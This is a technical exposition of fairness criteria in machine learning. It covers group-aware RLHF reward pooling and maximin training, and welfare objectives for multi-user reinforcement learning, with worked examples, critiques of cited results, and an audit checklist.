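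Language models and most classifiers minimize the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let $g_i = e^{-f_i}$, the geometric mean of those probabilities over group $i$'s data. Then

$$-\sum_i f_i = \sum_i \log g_i,$$

so minimizing the plain sum of the groups' losses is already proportional fairness in $g_i$. Another method, tilted empirical risk minimization, minimizes $\sum_i e^{t f_i}$ for some $t > 0$. Zhang and colleagues list no fairness principle for it, but with this loss the sum equals $\sum_i g_i^{-t}$, which is alpha-fairness in $g_i$ with $\alpha = 1 + t$. An engineer who wants true alpha-fairness with a cross-entropy loss should therefore exponentiate the losses rather than raise them to a power.

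### Sharing out progress between tasks

A single network that learns several tasks raises the same problem, with tasks in place of groups. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, define a task's utility as the rate at which the next training step reduces its loss. If $g_i$ now stands for the gradient of task $i$'s loss and the parameters move against a direction $d$ of limited length, that rate is $g_i^\top d$. Maximizing the alpha-fair sum of the rates gives

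$$d = \sum_i w_i g_i, \qquad w_i = (g_i^\top d)^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, and task 2's gradient is ten times as long, perhaps only because its loss is in a smaller unit. Each task's progress is then proportional to the length of its gradient raised to the power $2/(1+\alpha)$. Task 2 progresses 100 times as fast as task 1 under the sum ($\alpha = 0$), 10 times as fast at $\alpha = 1$, 4.6 times as fast at $\alpha = 2$, and equally fast under maximin. At $\alpha = 1$, each task makes the same fraction of the progress it could make alone, and rescaling a loss doesn't change the direction of the step.

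Ban and Ji tested the method on 40 face-attribute recognition tasks and on 11 tasks of predicting molecular properties measured in different units. The table shows the average percentage by which performance on the tasks was worse than when a separate network learned each one. The third row shows a method whose steps Ban and Ji compare to maximin.

| Method | Faces | Molecules |
| --- | --- | --- |
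| Sum of losses | 4.15 | 177.6 |
| Alpha-fair progress | 0.37 | 57.9 |
| Maximin progress (MGDA) | 14.85 | 120.5 |

The sum does badly on molecules, where the units differ most, and maximin does worst on faces, where there are many tasks. However, this approach divides progress among tasks or groups without taking into account how well each is already doing. A group that is far behind therefore gets no priority, so the approach suits tasks better than groups of people.

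### Pooling feedback from groups that disagree

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the language model's reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The reward model usually assumes that a rater prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability

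$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model.

Developers who train one reward model on all raters' choices adopt an aggregation rule without choosing it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. This rule can rank responses differently from the sum of the groups' rewards. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that picks response A over B 63% of the time, and 20% to a group that picks A only 5% of the time. Overall, raters pick A 51% of the time, so the pooled model gives A the higher reward. Separate reward models would put A ahead by 0.53 for the first group and behind by 2.94 for the second. The average, weighted by group size, is −0.16, which favors B.

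Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured the effect with 971 comparisons made by 60 simulated raters, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, slightly worse than chance, with 56.2% accuracy for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst. When they sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a reward model on each, overall accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

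They attribute the gap to majority preferences crowding out minority ones, but all three groups had the same number of raters, so conflicting tastes are a better explanation. The test set had about 80 comparisons per group, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 6 points. Chance could explain the smaller gap, but not the gains of 28 and 33 points in the two groups that the pooled model served worst. They trained only reward models, not a language model that uses them, and training separate reward models leaves open how to combine them.

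### Maximin and the problem of small groups

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines them with maximin. It fits a reward model to each group's comparisons and then trains the language model to maximize

$$\min_i \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_i(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigr],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's response, and the KL term the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each step, the group with the lowest average reward determines the update.

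In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) studied what happens when that group also supplies little of the data. In their first test, a small language model wrote movie reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the second, a model solved grade school math problems. Both groups gave some credit for correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues used formulas in place of the groups' judgments, so they could compute how well each model served the minority.

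| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true formulas as rewards, maximin training gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. With learned rewards, MaxMin-RLHF gave it lower scores, and its score on reviews fell as its share shrank. The shortfall comes from error in the reward models, because giving a group all the weight helps little if its reward model is inaccurate. The error in a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so it is about 4.5 times as large at a 1% share as at 20%.

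The "shared" columns show Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy. All groups share one layer of the reward model, which learns common traits, such as a preference for correct answers, from everybody's data. Each group has its own small set of weights on those traits. This improved results on reviews at every minority share but worsened them on math at 15% and 20%, probably because the minority had enough data at those shares for its own reward model and the shared layer constrained it. The math results for MaxMin-RLHF also don't fall steadily with the minority's share, so that trend is less certain than the one for reviews.

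Federated learning has the same difficulty. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the agnostic method's performance guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples. A phone may have a few hundred, so the paper pools clients into larger domains and protects the worst-performing domain. Another remedy is to collect more data from the groups that need it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare functions to choose which feedback to buy with a fixed budget. It shows that maximizing average utility can leave a subgroup below its minimum requirement even when the budget could meet every group's, and that suitable welfare weights fix this.

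Noise can also put the weight on the wrong group. Suppose a large group has a utility of 0.50, estimated exactly, and a small group has a utility of 0.55, estimated with a standard error of 0.10. Maximin then gives all the weight to the small group in 31% of steps, because its estimate falls below 0.50. Under alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 1$, an estimate of 0.45 instead of 0.55 raises the small group's weight by only 22%.

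### Average, minimum and adaptive weights compared

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compare three ways to combine group rewards on survey questions. The groups are countries in one survey, GlobalQA, and US demographic groups in the other, OpinionQA. The model makes one prediction for all groups, either of the distribution of answers or of their ranking by popularity. Each group's reward is the similarity between this prediction and the group's answers. A second model, trained on the surveys and then frozen, supplies those answers, so the first model trains without human raters.

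The first two methods use the average and the minimum of the group rewards. The third, APPA, keeps a running score $h_i$ for each group, equal to 80% of the old score plus 20% of the group's latest average reward. If the noise in successive rewards is independent, this smoothing cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third. Group $i$'s weight is roughly proportional to $e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}$, so a group whose running score is 0.1 lower gets 2.7 times the weight. For utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are about 0.96, 0.04 and 0.002, which is close to maximin. When Jain's index of the group rewards, averaged over questions, reaches 0.99, APPA switches to the plain average.

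Each cell gives the average score across groups, followed by the lowest group's score.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlobalQA distributions, Gemma 2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| GlobalQA distributions, Qwen 0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| GlobalQA rankings, Gemma 2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
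| OpinionQA rankings, Llama 3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| OpinionQA rankings, Qwen 0.6B | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

APPA's largest gain over average weighting for the lowest group was 28%, on GlobalQA rankings with Gemma. In the ranking task, the lowest group did better under training on the minimum than under average training for all six combinations of model and survey. On GlobalQA distributions, this was true for only one of three models.

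One reason is that this method takes the minimum separately for each question, while the table reports each group's average over all questions. Suppose one option gives two groups rewards of (0.9, 0.3) on one question and (0.3, 0.9) on another, and a second option gives both groups 0.4 on both questions. Maximizing the lowest reward on each question selects the second option, because its lowest reward is 0.4 rather than 0.3, even though both groups would average 0.6 under the first. MaxMin-RLHF averages over questions before it takes the minimum, so it would select the first option.

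The results for APPA are also less conclusive than they look. On GlobalQA distributions, the lowest group was only 0.01 to 0.03 below the average group, so APPA gave it at most about 1.3 times the average group's weight. This is close to weighting the groups equally, yet Qwen scored 0.824 with APPA and 0.726 with average training, which was just below its 0.730 before reinforcement learning. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gap, and the tables show no error margins. On OpinionQA rankings, for two of the three models, all three methods left the lowest group slightly worse off than supervised training alone.

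### When the worst-off group cannot improve

Srewa and colleagues warn that training on the minimum can stall, most clearly when one group has noisy labels. If 40% of that group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, no model can agree with more than about 60% of them. Once the model reaches that limit, the group's gradient is close to zero. If the other groups are at 70% and could reach 95%, maximin still puts all its weight on the noisy group, so training stops for every group. Alpha-fairness and a GGF with positive weights keep improving the other groups.

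One way to keep maximin is to divide each group's utility by the utility that a model trained for that group alone achieves. If noisy labels limit a group's own model to 60%, the group then counts as fully served at 60%. This requires an extra training run for each group, and it removes any priority for groups that are hard to serve for reasons other than noise.

Training can also stall when two groups have equal utility and their gradients point in opposite directions. Each step helps one group and makes the other the worst-off, so the next step undoes it. Smaller steps and running averages like APPA's reduce this oscillation.

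### Reward models without a common scale

Maximin compares levels of reward across groups, but the levels from separately fitted reward models aren't comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves the predicted choices the same but can change which group has the lowest reward. Developers can set each group's zero by subtracting the average reward of the starting model's responses, so that utility measures the gain over the starting model.

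The unit of reward is also arbitrary, because it depends on how consistently raters choose. Suppose group 1 picks its favorite of two responses 95% of the time and group 2 picks the other response 60% of the time. The fitted rewards differ by 2.94 for group 1 and by 0.41 for group 2. If the model gives group 1's favorite a fraction $t$ of the time, and we count each group's less preferred response as zero, the groups' utilities are $2.94t$ and $0.41(1-t)$. Maximin equalizes them at $t = 0.12$, so group 2 gets its favorite 88% of the time, even though its members may hardly care or its raters may have been careless. Maximizing the product of the utilities gives each group its favorite half the time, whatever the units.

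Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result that the worst-off group under maximin is the one whose rewards favor particular responses least sharply. This requires a fixed zero point for each group's rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing how sharply those rewards favor particular responses.

Comparisons may not even reveal how strongly a single group feels. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the welfare of the best fixed mix of responses for a group divided by the welfare the group actually gets. For utilities between 0 and 1, they give an algorithm whose worst-case distortion, with enough data, approaches

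$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1},$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably a rater chooses the response with the higher utility. This is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.07 at $\beta = 4$. Perfectly reliable raters make it infinite, because somebody who always picks A over B gives no hint of whether the difference is large or small.

Their algorithm also learns a policy that can give different responses to users from different groups. It compares each group only with its own best fixed mix, so it needs no common scale across groups. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.12 for serving the coffees at random and 1.28 for a method that learns one mix for everybody. Compared with random serving, the single mix raised average welfare but lowered it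 for several subgroups.

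## Training a policy that serves several users over time

Two people want the same indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The decision maker can give it to one of them or toss a coin. With the coin toss each person expects 0.5, but the actual outcome is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). A welfare function $W$ can therefore score the toss in two ways. The *welfare of expected returns* applies $W$ to each person's average outcome, and *expected welfare* averages $W$ over the actual outcomes:

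$$W(\mathbb{E}[u]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[W(u)].$$

If $W$ is the geometric mean, which ranks allocations in the same order as the product of utilities, the coin toss has a welfare of expected utilities of 0.5 and an expected welfare of 0. For a concave $W$, the expected welfare is never larger than the welfare of expected utilities (Jensen's inequality). The two are equal for every lottery only if $W$ is linear, like the sum.

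Anyone who uses *reinforcement learning* for several users has to choose between the two. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of its environment. Its rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, and the total reward it collects, often with later rewards discounted, is its *return*. With several users, each step produces a vector of rewards, one entry per user, and chance affects the reward each user receives.

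### Is a coin toss fair?

The economist Peter Diamond raised this question in 1967, in a comment on Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Harsanyi had assumed that a society should rank uncertain prospects by expected welfare. A symmetric function scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so tossing a coin to decide who gets the good has the same expected welfare as giving it to person 1. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives person 2 a chance. The welfare of expected returns is also higher for the toss, because any function that rewards an even spread scores (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0).

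Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted the lottery had any value of its own, and that if it did, the lottery of birth had already given everyone a chance. Another problem arises after the toss. Suppose the coin favors person 1. The decision maker then prefers tossing again, which offers (0.5, 0.5), to accepting (1, 0), and this repeats after every toss. Mark Machina discussed this loop in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat for two children. He argued that her choice should depend on the toss that has already happened.

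The philosopher John Broome suggested including fairness in the description of the outcome. Losing after a fair toss is then a better outcome for person 2 than never having had a chance. If we give that loss a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the toss also has higher expected welfare. But a program can no longer compute the utilities from what happened alone, because they also depend on what could have happened.

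Maximizing expected welfare also has a drawback: it can violate the Pareto principle applied to what each person expects to receive. If the alternative to the toss is a certain (0.49, 0.49), both people expect more from the toss, but the certain option has higher expected Nash welfare. This would be true even if the certain option were (0.01, 0.01).

Repetition shrinks the disagreement between expected welfare and the welfare of expected outcomes. If a coin toss decides which of the same two people gets a good each day for 100 days, each expects 50 goods, and a typical split is about 46 to 54. The expected geometric mean is about 49.75, against 50 for the geometric mean of the expectations. So it matters whether the entries stand for the same people each time. A district that gets its parcels every other day is well served over a year, but a patient who loses a lottery for a single treatment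 has no later rounds to make up for it.

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether to maximize expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximize expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when every episode is unfair. Siddique and colleagues applied the GGF to expected returns in 2020. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) defend that choice in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* and say that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. That claim is too strong, because expected welfare is the stricter criterion for actual outcomes, although it does not guarantee a balanced average.

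### When a policy needs randomness, and when it needs memory

A *stationary* policy chooses in the same way whenever it is in the same state, whatever happened before. For the welfare of expected returns, some stationary policy is always optimal, provided that it may choose at random. Siddique and colleagues prove this for any monotone function. The reason is that expected returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Write $d(s,a)$ for that frequency. Whatever policy produced $d$, even one that remembers everything, the stationary policy

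$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

produces the same frequencies and so the same expected returns for every user.

The frequencies obey linear constraints, so maximizing a concave $W$ over them is a convex problem. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) work through a case with one state and two actions, which give the two users rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1). If the policy takes the first action with probability $p$, the expected returns are $3 - 2p$ and $1 + 3p$. Their product is largest at $p = 7/12$, where the expected returns are 1.83 and 2.75 and the product is 5.04, compared with 4 for always taking the first action and 3 for always taking the second. By contrast, a policy that maximizes expected Nash welfare always takes the first action.

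Maximizing a weighted sum of the users' rewards cannot single out this policy either. At the optimum, the marginal weights are 1/1.83 and 1/2.75. If these weights are held fixed, both actions score 2, so every policy ties, including the two that always take the same action.

The best policy can depend on where the process starts. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with GGF weights of 0.8 and 0.2. User 1 has already received 10 and user 2 nothing, and the last decision is between rewards of (0, 10) and (5, 5).

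| Last payment | Score of the payment alone | Score of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10) | 2 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |

A plan made at the beginning ends with (0, 10), but one made at the last step ends with (5, 5). Standard planning methods work backward from the end and assume that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how we got there. That assumption fails here, so they can return the wrong policy. This problem disappears with long-run average rewards if the policy can always get back to every state that matters. Siddique and colleagues show that the optimum then doesn't depend on the starting point.

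Memory is not strictly necessary in this example, because the last state always follows the same history. It becomes necessary under expected welfare when different histories lead to the same state. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of $n$ users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The policy then rewards everyone except one user of its choice. A policy that remembers who was rewarded first leaves out that user, so everybody ends with 1. A stationary policy has to guess, and is right with probability $1/n$. If it is wrong, somebody ends with 0, so its expected Nash welfare is $1/n$. If it guesses uniformly, it is still optimal for the welfare of expected rewards, because every user expects exactly 1.

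One way to restore step-by-step planning is to add each user's running total $R$ to the state and pay the policy for each increase in welfare. Siddique, Li and colleagues define the reward for a step that pays the vector $r$ as

$$W(R + r) - W(R).$$

In the example with a running total of (10, 0), the welfare so far is 2, so giving (0, 10) earns a reward of 8 and giving (5, 5) earns 5. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals minus a constant, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected welfare. They say that this also maximizes the welfare of expected returns, but in general it doesn't. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, tossing a coin for one good earns a reward of 0.2, the same as giving the good to person 1, although the welfare of the coin toss's expected returns is 0.5.

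Running totals can take a huge number of values, and no shortcut avoids this in general. Fan and colleagues prove this by translating the problem of dividing indivisible items into a reinforcement learning problem. The items arrive one at a time, each action names the user who gets the current item, and the reward is that user's value for it. A policy's Nash welfare is then the Nash welfare of the division. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always approximate the best division to within a certain constant factor. The same limit applies to finding the best policy, even when the environment is deterministic. Maximizing the welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty because the policy can assign items by lottery. If two users put the same values on a set of items, one coin toss for the whole set gives them equal expected returns, whereas finding an equal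 division may require searching through the combinations.

Fan and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method, Welfare Q-learning. For each state and action, it stores a vector of estimated future returns, one entry per user, and it chooses the action that maximizes the welfare of the rewards so far plus that estimate. They tested it on two small grid worlds, one where a taxi serves several routes and one where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. In both, Welfare Q-learning reached higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, the same method without memory, and a policy that switches between users at fixed intervals. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent went from neglecting swords to ignoring gems. The Nash agent gathered about the same mix as before, as we would expect, because changing one user's unit doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes.

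The proof that the stored estimates converge wrongly assumes that a small change in the estimates never causes a large change in the update. If two actions have estimates of (1, 4) and (4, 1.01), the update uses the second because its product is higher. Lowering 1.01 to 0.99 makes it use the first, which changes the result by about 3 for each user. An engineer should therefore check that the estimates settle down instead of relying on the theorem.

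### Two early methods

Two methods from 2019 and 2020 shaped this field. Later papers mostly use them as baselines or as examples of what to improve.

The first is the Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN, from Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. Here every user is itself a learning agent, and the agents compete for a common resource. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s average reward so far and $\bar u$ the mean over all agents. Agent $i$ learns to maximize

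$$\frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|},$$

where $c$ is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the experiments. The numerator rewards use of the resource, and the denominator punishes any distance from the mean, above or below.

This score is a proxy for a low CV, used because no single agent controls the group's CV. Like the CV, it can favor leveling down. Suppose four agents have 0.2 each and $c = 1$, so each has a score of 2. If one agent rises to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.2, its score drops to 0.52 and theirs to 1.07. Jiang and Lu prove that optimal agents use the whole resource and share it equally, but the proof assumes that, over unlimited time, the agents can divide any unused resource in any proportions. Under that assumption, the extra 0.1 could be split among all four. The guarantee doesn't cover resources that only one agent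 can use.

A single policy had trouble learning from this reward, so each agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. The first sub-policy is trained to maximize the agent's own reward, and the other three are trained to behave differently from one another. After training, agents below the mean mostly select the first sub-policy, and agents above it mostly select the others.

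In the job-scheduling test, four agents move on a 5-by-5 grid, and whoever stands on one particular square earns 1 per step.

| Agents maximize | Use of the resource | CV | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| The lowest reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FEN's reward, no controller | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
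| FEN's reward, with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Jiang and Lu divide by $n-1$ in the CV; dividing by $n$ would give 1.36 instead of 1.57 and 0.15 instead of 0.17. FEN lowered use by 6 percentage points and raised the lowest utility from 0 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 under a perfectly equal split.

Much of the gain came from the controller rather than the fairness reward. When Jiang and Lu added the same controller to the agents that maximize the lowest reward, resource use rose from 47% to 62%.

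In a second test, ten agents chase targets and grow larger and faster with each catch, so early luck leads to more catches later. Self-interested agents caught 791 targets in total, and the least successful caught 1. With FEN, the total was 830 and the least successful caught 79. The learned sub-policies mattered less here than FEN's design would lead one to expect, since replacing all but the selfish one with random moves still gave a total of 834 and a minimum of 66.

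The second method, from Siddique and colleagues in 2020, trains one policy to serve several users by maximizing the GGF of their expected returns. They adapted three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action and takes the best one, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The adapted DQN predicts a vector of returns. After each step, it picks the follow-up action with the highest GGF in the state that happened to occur, but it should average over the possible next states before applying the GGF.

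In one example, the policy reaches state X or state Y with equal probability. It can give the two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0.4, 0.4) in X, and (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) in Y. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off user and 1/3 on the other, each unequal reward scores 0.33 and the equal one scores 0.4, so the adapted DQN picks (0.4, 0.4) in both states. Choosing (1, 0) in X and (0, 1) in Y would give each user an expected 0.5, which scores higher. The adapted DQN misses this because it optimizes the expected GGF score, which is a lower bound on the intended objective. The adapted A2C and PPO avoid the problem by estimating each user's expected return from the starting states, sorting the estimates, and weighting each user's learning signal by rank. They can also learn randomized policies.

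The users in the three tests were two species (sea otters and the abalone they eat), four roads at a traffic light, and 16 computers in a data center. Each user had half the weight of the next worse-off one, so the worse-off species counted twice as much as the other, and the worst-off computer counted about as much as the other 15 together. In every test the GGF versions had a higher GGF score and a lower CV than the originals. Siddique and colleagues also compared averages in the first two tests, where the GGF versions had a lower average species density and a longer average wait at the traffic light. The adapted DQN did well with two species but was weaker at the traffic light, where the adapted PPO was best. PPO's random choice of actions may have helped there, since the state doesn't include everything that matters.

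### Agents that learn together under alpha-fairness

FEN's reward depends on the whole history, which breaks the usual assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and actions. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the rewards alone and change the shared objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Bigl[\sum_i U_\alpha\bigl(\nu + V_i(s_0)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

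$V_i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from the starting state $s_0$, $U_\alpha$ is the alpha-fair function, and the constant $\nu > 0$ keeps its argument positive. The objective combines the two criteria. A coin toss after the start counts as fair because the objective depends only on the agents' expected returns from the starting state, but the objective scores each starting state separately, so a random start that favors one agent counts as unfair.

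Each agent's learning signal gets the weight $(\nu + V_i)^{-\alpha}$. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each takes earlier agents' changes into account. A penalty limits how far any policy moves in one round. Xu and colleagues prove that under this scheme the objective never falls and the policies approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can improve the objective by changing only its own policy.

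An equilibrium can still be poor. If apples grow only when two agents clean a river together, it is an equilibrium for neither to clean, because one agent cleaning alone achieves nothing. The proof also assumes exact values, a finite number of states, and positive rewards. The penalty has to grow as $\nu$ shrinks, because one of its terms is proportional to $\nu^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 1$, halving $\nu$ makes this term four times as large, so if some agents may earn almost nothing, the others have to learn slowly.

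Xu and colleagues tested two practical approximations on two games about shared resources, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, where apples regrow only if enough remain, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the versions that maximize the sum, with a lower Gini index. In CleanUp, where somebody has to clean the river before apples grow, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier method without any guarantee seemed to do better. The plots show only how much each curve fluctuates during training, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

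Training became unstable for $\alpha$ above 1. At these values the weights concentrate on the agents that do worst, and if one of them is stuck, its noisy signal drives the updates for all agents. Smaller steps helped only partly.

### Learning from a fixed data set

A hospital or power company can't let a program experiment freely, but it may have records of past decisions. Kim, Lee and colleagues train a policy on such records alone. They maximize the alpha-fair welfare of expected returns, minus a penalty $\beta$ times the distance between the new policy's actions and those in the records. Without the penalty, the policy could favor actions when there is little data on their effects.

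A concave function of expected returns is hard to estimate from samples, so the method learns a single weight for each user along with the policy. At the optimum, this weight equals the user's marginal weight, which is 1 divided by the user's return for proportional fairness. The penalty also removes the ties that made fixed weights fail in the two-action example. If the records contain the first action 70% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the best policy takes it 66% of the time instead of 58%, and this policy is the only optimum for its weights.

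In one test, an agent walks through four connected rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different user. The data were 300 random walks.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks in the records | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| FairDICE, sum of returns | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, proportional fairness | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Proportional fairness lowered the total by 5% and made the three returns nearly equal. On simulated robots, FairDICE matched or beat the best result that other methods reached after trying 30 weightings. But the "users" there were goals such as speed and energy saving, so those tests are better evidence about the optimizer than about fairness to people. The method requires a strictly concave function of each user's return, which excludes maximin and the GGF.

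### How much of the past to remember

A policy that tracks running totals needs a rule for how long old allocations count. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let them fade:

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p\, Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t.$$

Here $u_i^t$ is the utility user $i$ receives at step $t$, and $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 (no memory) and 1 (perfect recall). When $\gamma_p < 1$, the memory never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1 - \gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most utility a user can receive in one step. When $\gamma_p = 1$, it can grow without limit. At $\gamma_p = 0.99$, an allocation loses half its influence after 69 steps.

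Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice is the only user for ten steps and gets 1 unit in each, and then Bob joins. Under maximin with perfect recall, Bob gets the next ten units. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, he gets only five in a row before they start sharing. Kumar and Yeoh think that perfect recall can be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob. If she had got her ten units by shutting him out, forgetting them would be hard to defend. The right $\gamma_p$ therefore depends on why the early gap arose.

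In the experiment, a program gave out two items per step among ten users, two of whom always valued them highly. The reward was mostly the change in the memory's welfare, measured by maximin or Nash welfare. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps it was no fairer than no memory, while the discounted versions still kept the Gini index low. A short memory ($\gamma_p = 0.9$) was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed a longer one ($\gamma_p = 0.99$) because its score changes only when the worst-off user gains.

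Kumar and Yeoh conclude that discounting is necessary for long horizons. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because the network received the raw totals, which grow to values that were rare in training. Under maximin or a GGF, the ranking of options depends only on the gaps between users' totals, which stay small as long as the policy is fair. Perfect recall might have worked if the network had received these gaps instead.

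If each reward is the change in the memory's welfare and future rewards are not discounted, the rewards add up to the final welfare, so a policy could favor the two high-value users for 9,000 steps and even things out at the end. Discounting removes most of this incentive, because the total reward is then something like the average welfare over time.

### Making a trained policy fairer without retraining it

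Retraining is expensive, and the people affected may ask for fairness only after a system is in use. Siddique, Li and colleagues leave the trained policy untouched and add a small second network. It takes the current state and the users' running totals, and it estimates how much each action would add to the GGF. The system then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\; e^{\lambda\, q(a)},$$

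where $q(a)$ is the standardized estimate and $\lambda$ sets its influence. The second network learns from runs of the original policy with a little random exploration.

With the two species, this adjustment gave the lowest CV, the highest minimum population, and sometimes a better GGF score than policies trained on the GGF from the start. The result was very different in a test with four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table shows the total harvest, then the harvest of the worst-served crop.

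| Algorithm | Original | Adjusted | Trained on the GGF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 700, 0.01 | 804, 0.03 | 483, 52 |
| A2C | 600, 0.01 | 695, 0.02 | 614, 0.00 |
| DQN | 530, 0.09 | 639, 0.22 | 619, 0.05 |

The adjustment raised the total by 15% to 21% but left the worst-served crop at almost nothing, probably because the original policies harvested almost only one crop, so the second network had seen few examples of what harvesting the others would bring. Multiplying the original probabilities also does little for actions that the original policy almost never takes. Only PPO trained on the GGF raised the worst-served crop, and it reduced the total by 31%. The other two algorithms did not raise that crop even with full training.

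## Checking what the trained system does

Training can stop short of the best solution, and a system can also earn a high score in a way that nobody intended. An audit therefore measures what people actually receive, on cases that played no part in training. These are the checks, in order, with the fault that each one reveals:

1. Publish the whole utility vector, labeled by person or group. Summaries can hide who has what. For example, (1, 2, 6, 7) and (1, 3, 4, 8) have the same mean, minimum and coefficient of variation, but the second-worst-off person has 2 in one and 3 in the other.
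2. Score the vector on the objective that the system optimized. If the objective is proportional fairness and training turned (2, 9) into (3, 5), the product of utilities fell from 18 to 15, so the training failed by its own standard.
3. Add the mean, the minimum and one inequality measure. If (4, 8) becomes (3, 5), the Gini index improves from 0.17 to 0.13, although both people lost.
4. Compare with the utilitarian and maximin solutions. Suppose the system produces (4, 5), the largest possible total is 14 and the maximin solution is (5, 6). The maximin solution has both a higher total and a higher minimum, so concern for the worst-off cannot explain the lost total.
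5. Look for people who lost while nobody gained. If the system produces (4, 5, 6) and could have produced (4, 5, 8), person 3 loses 2 for nothing.
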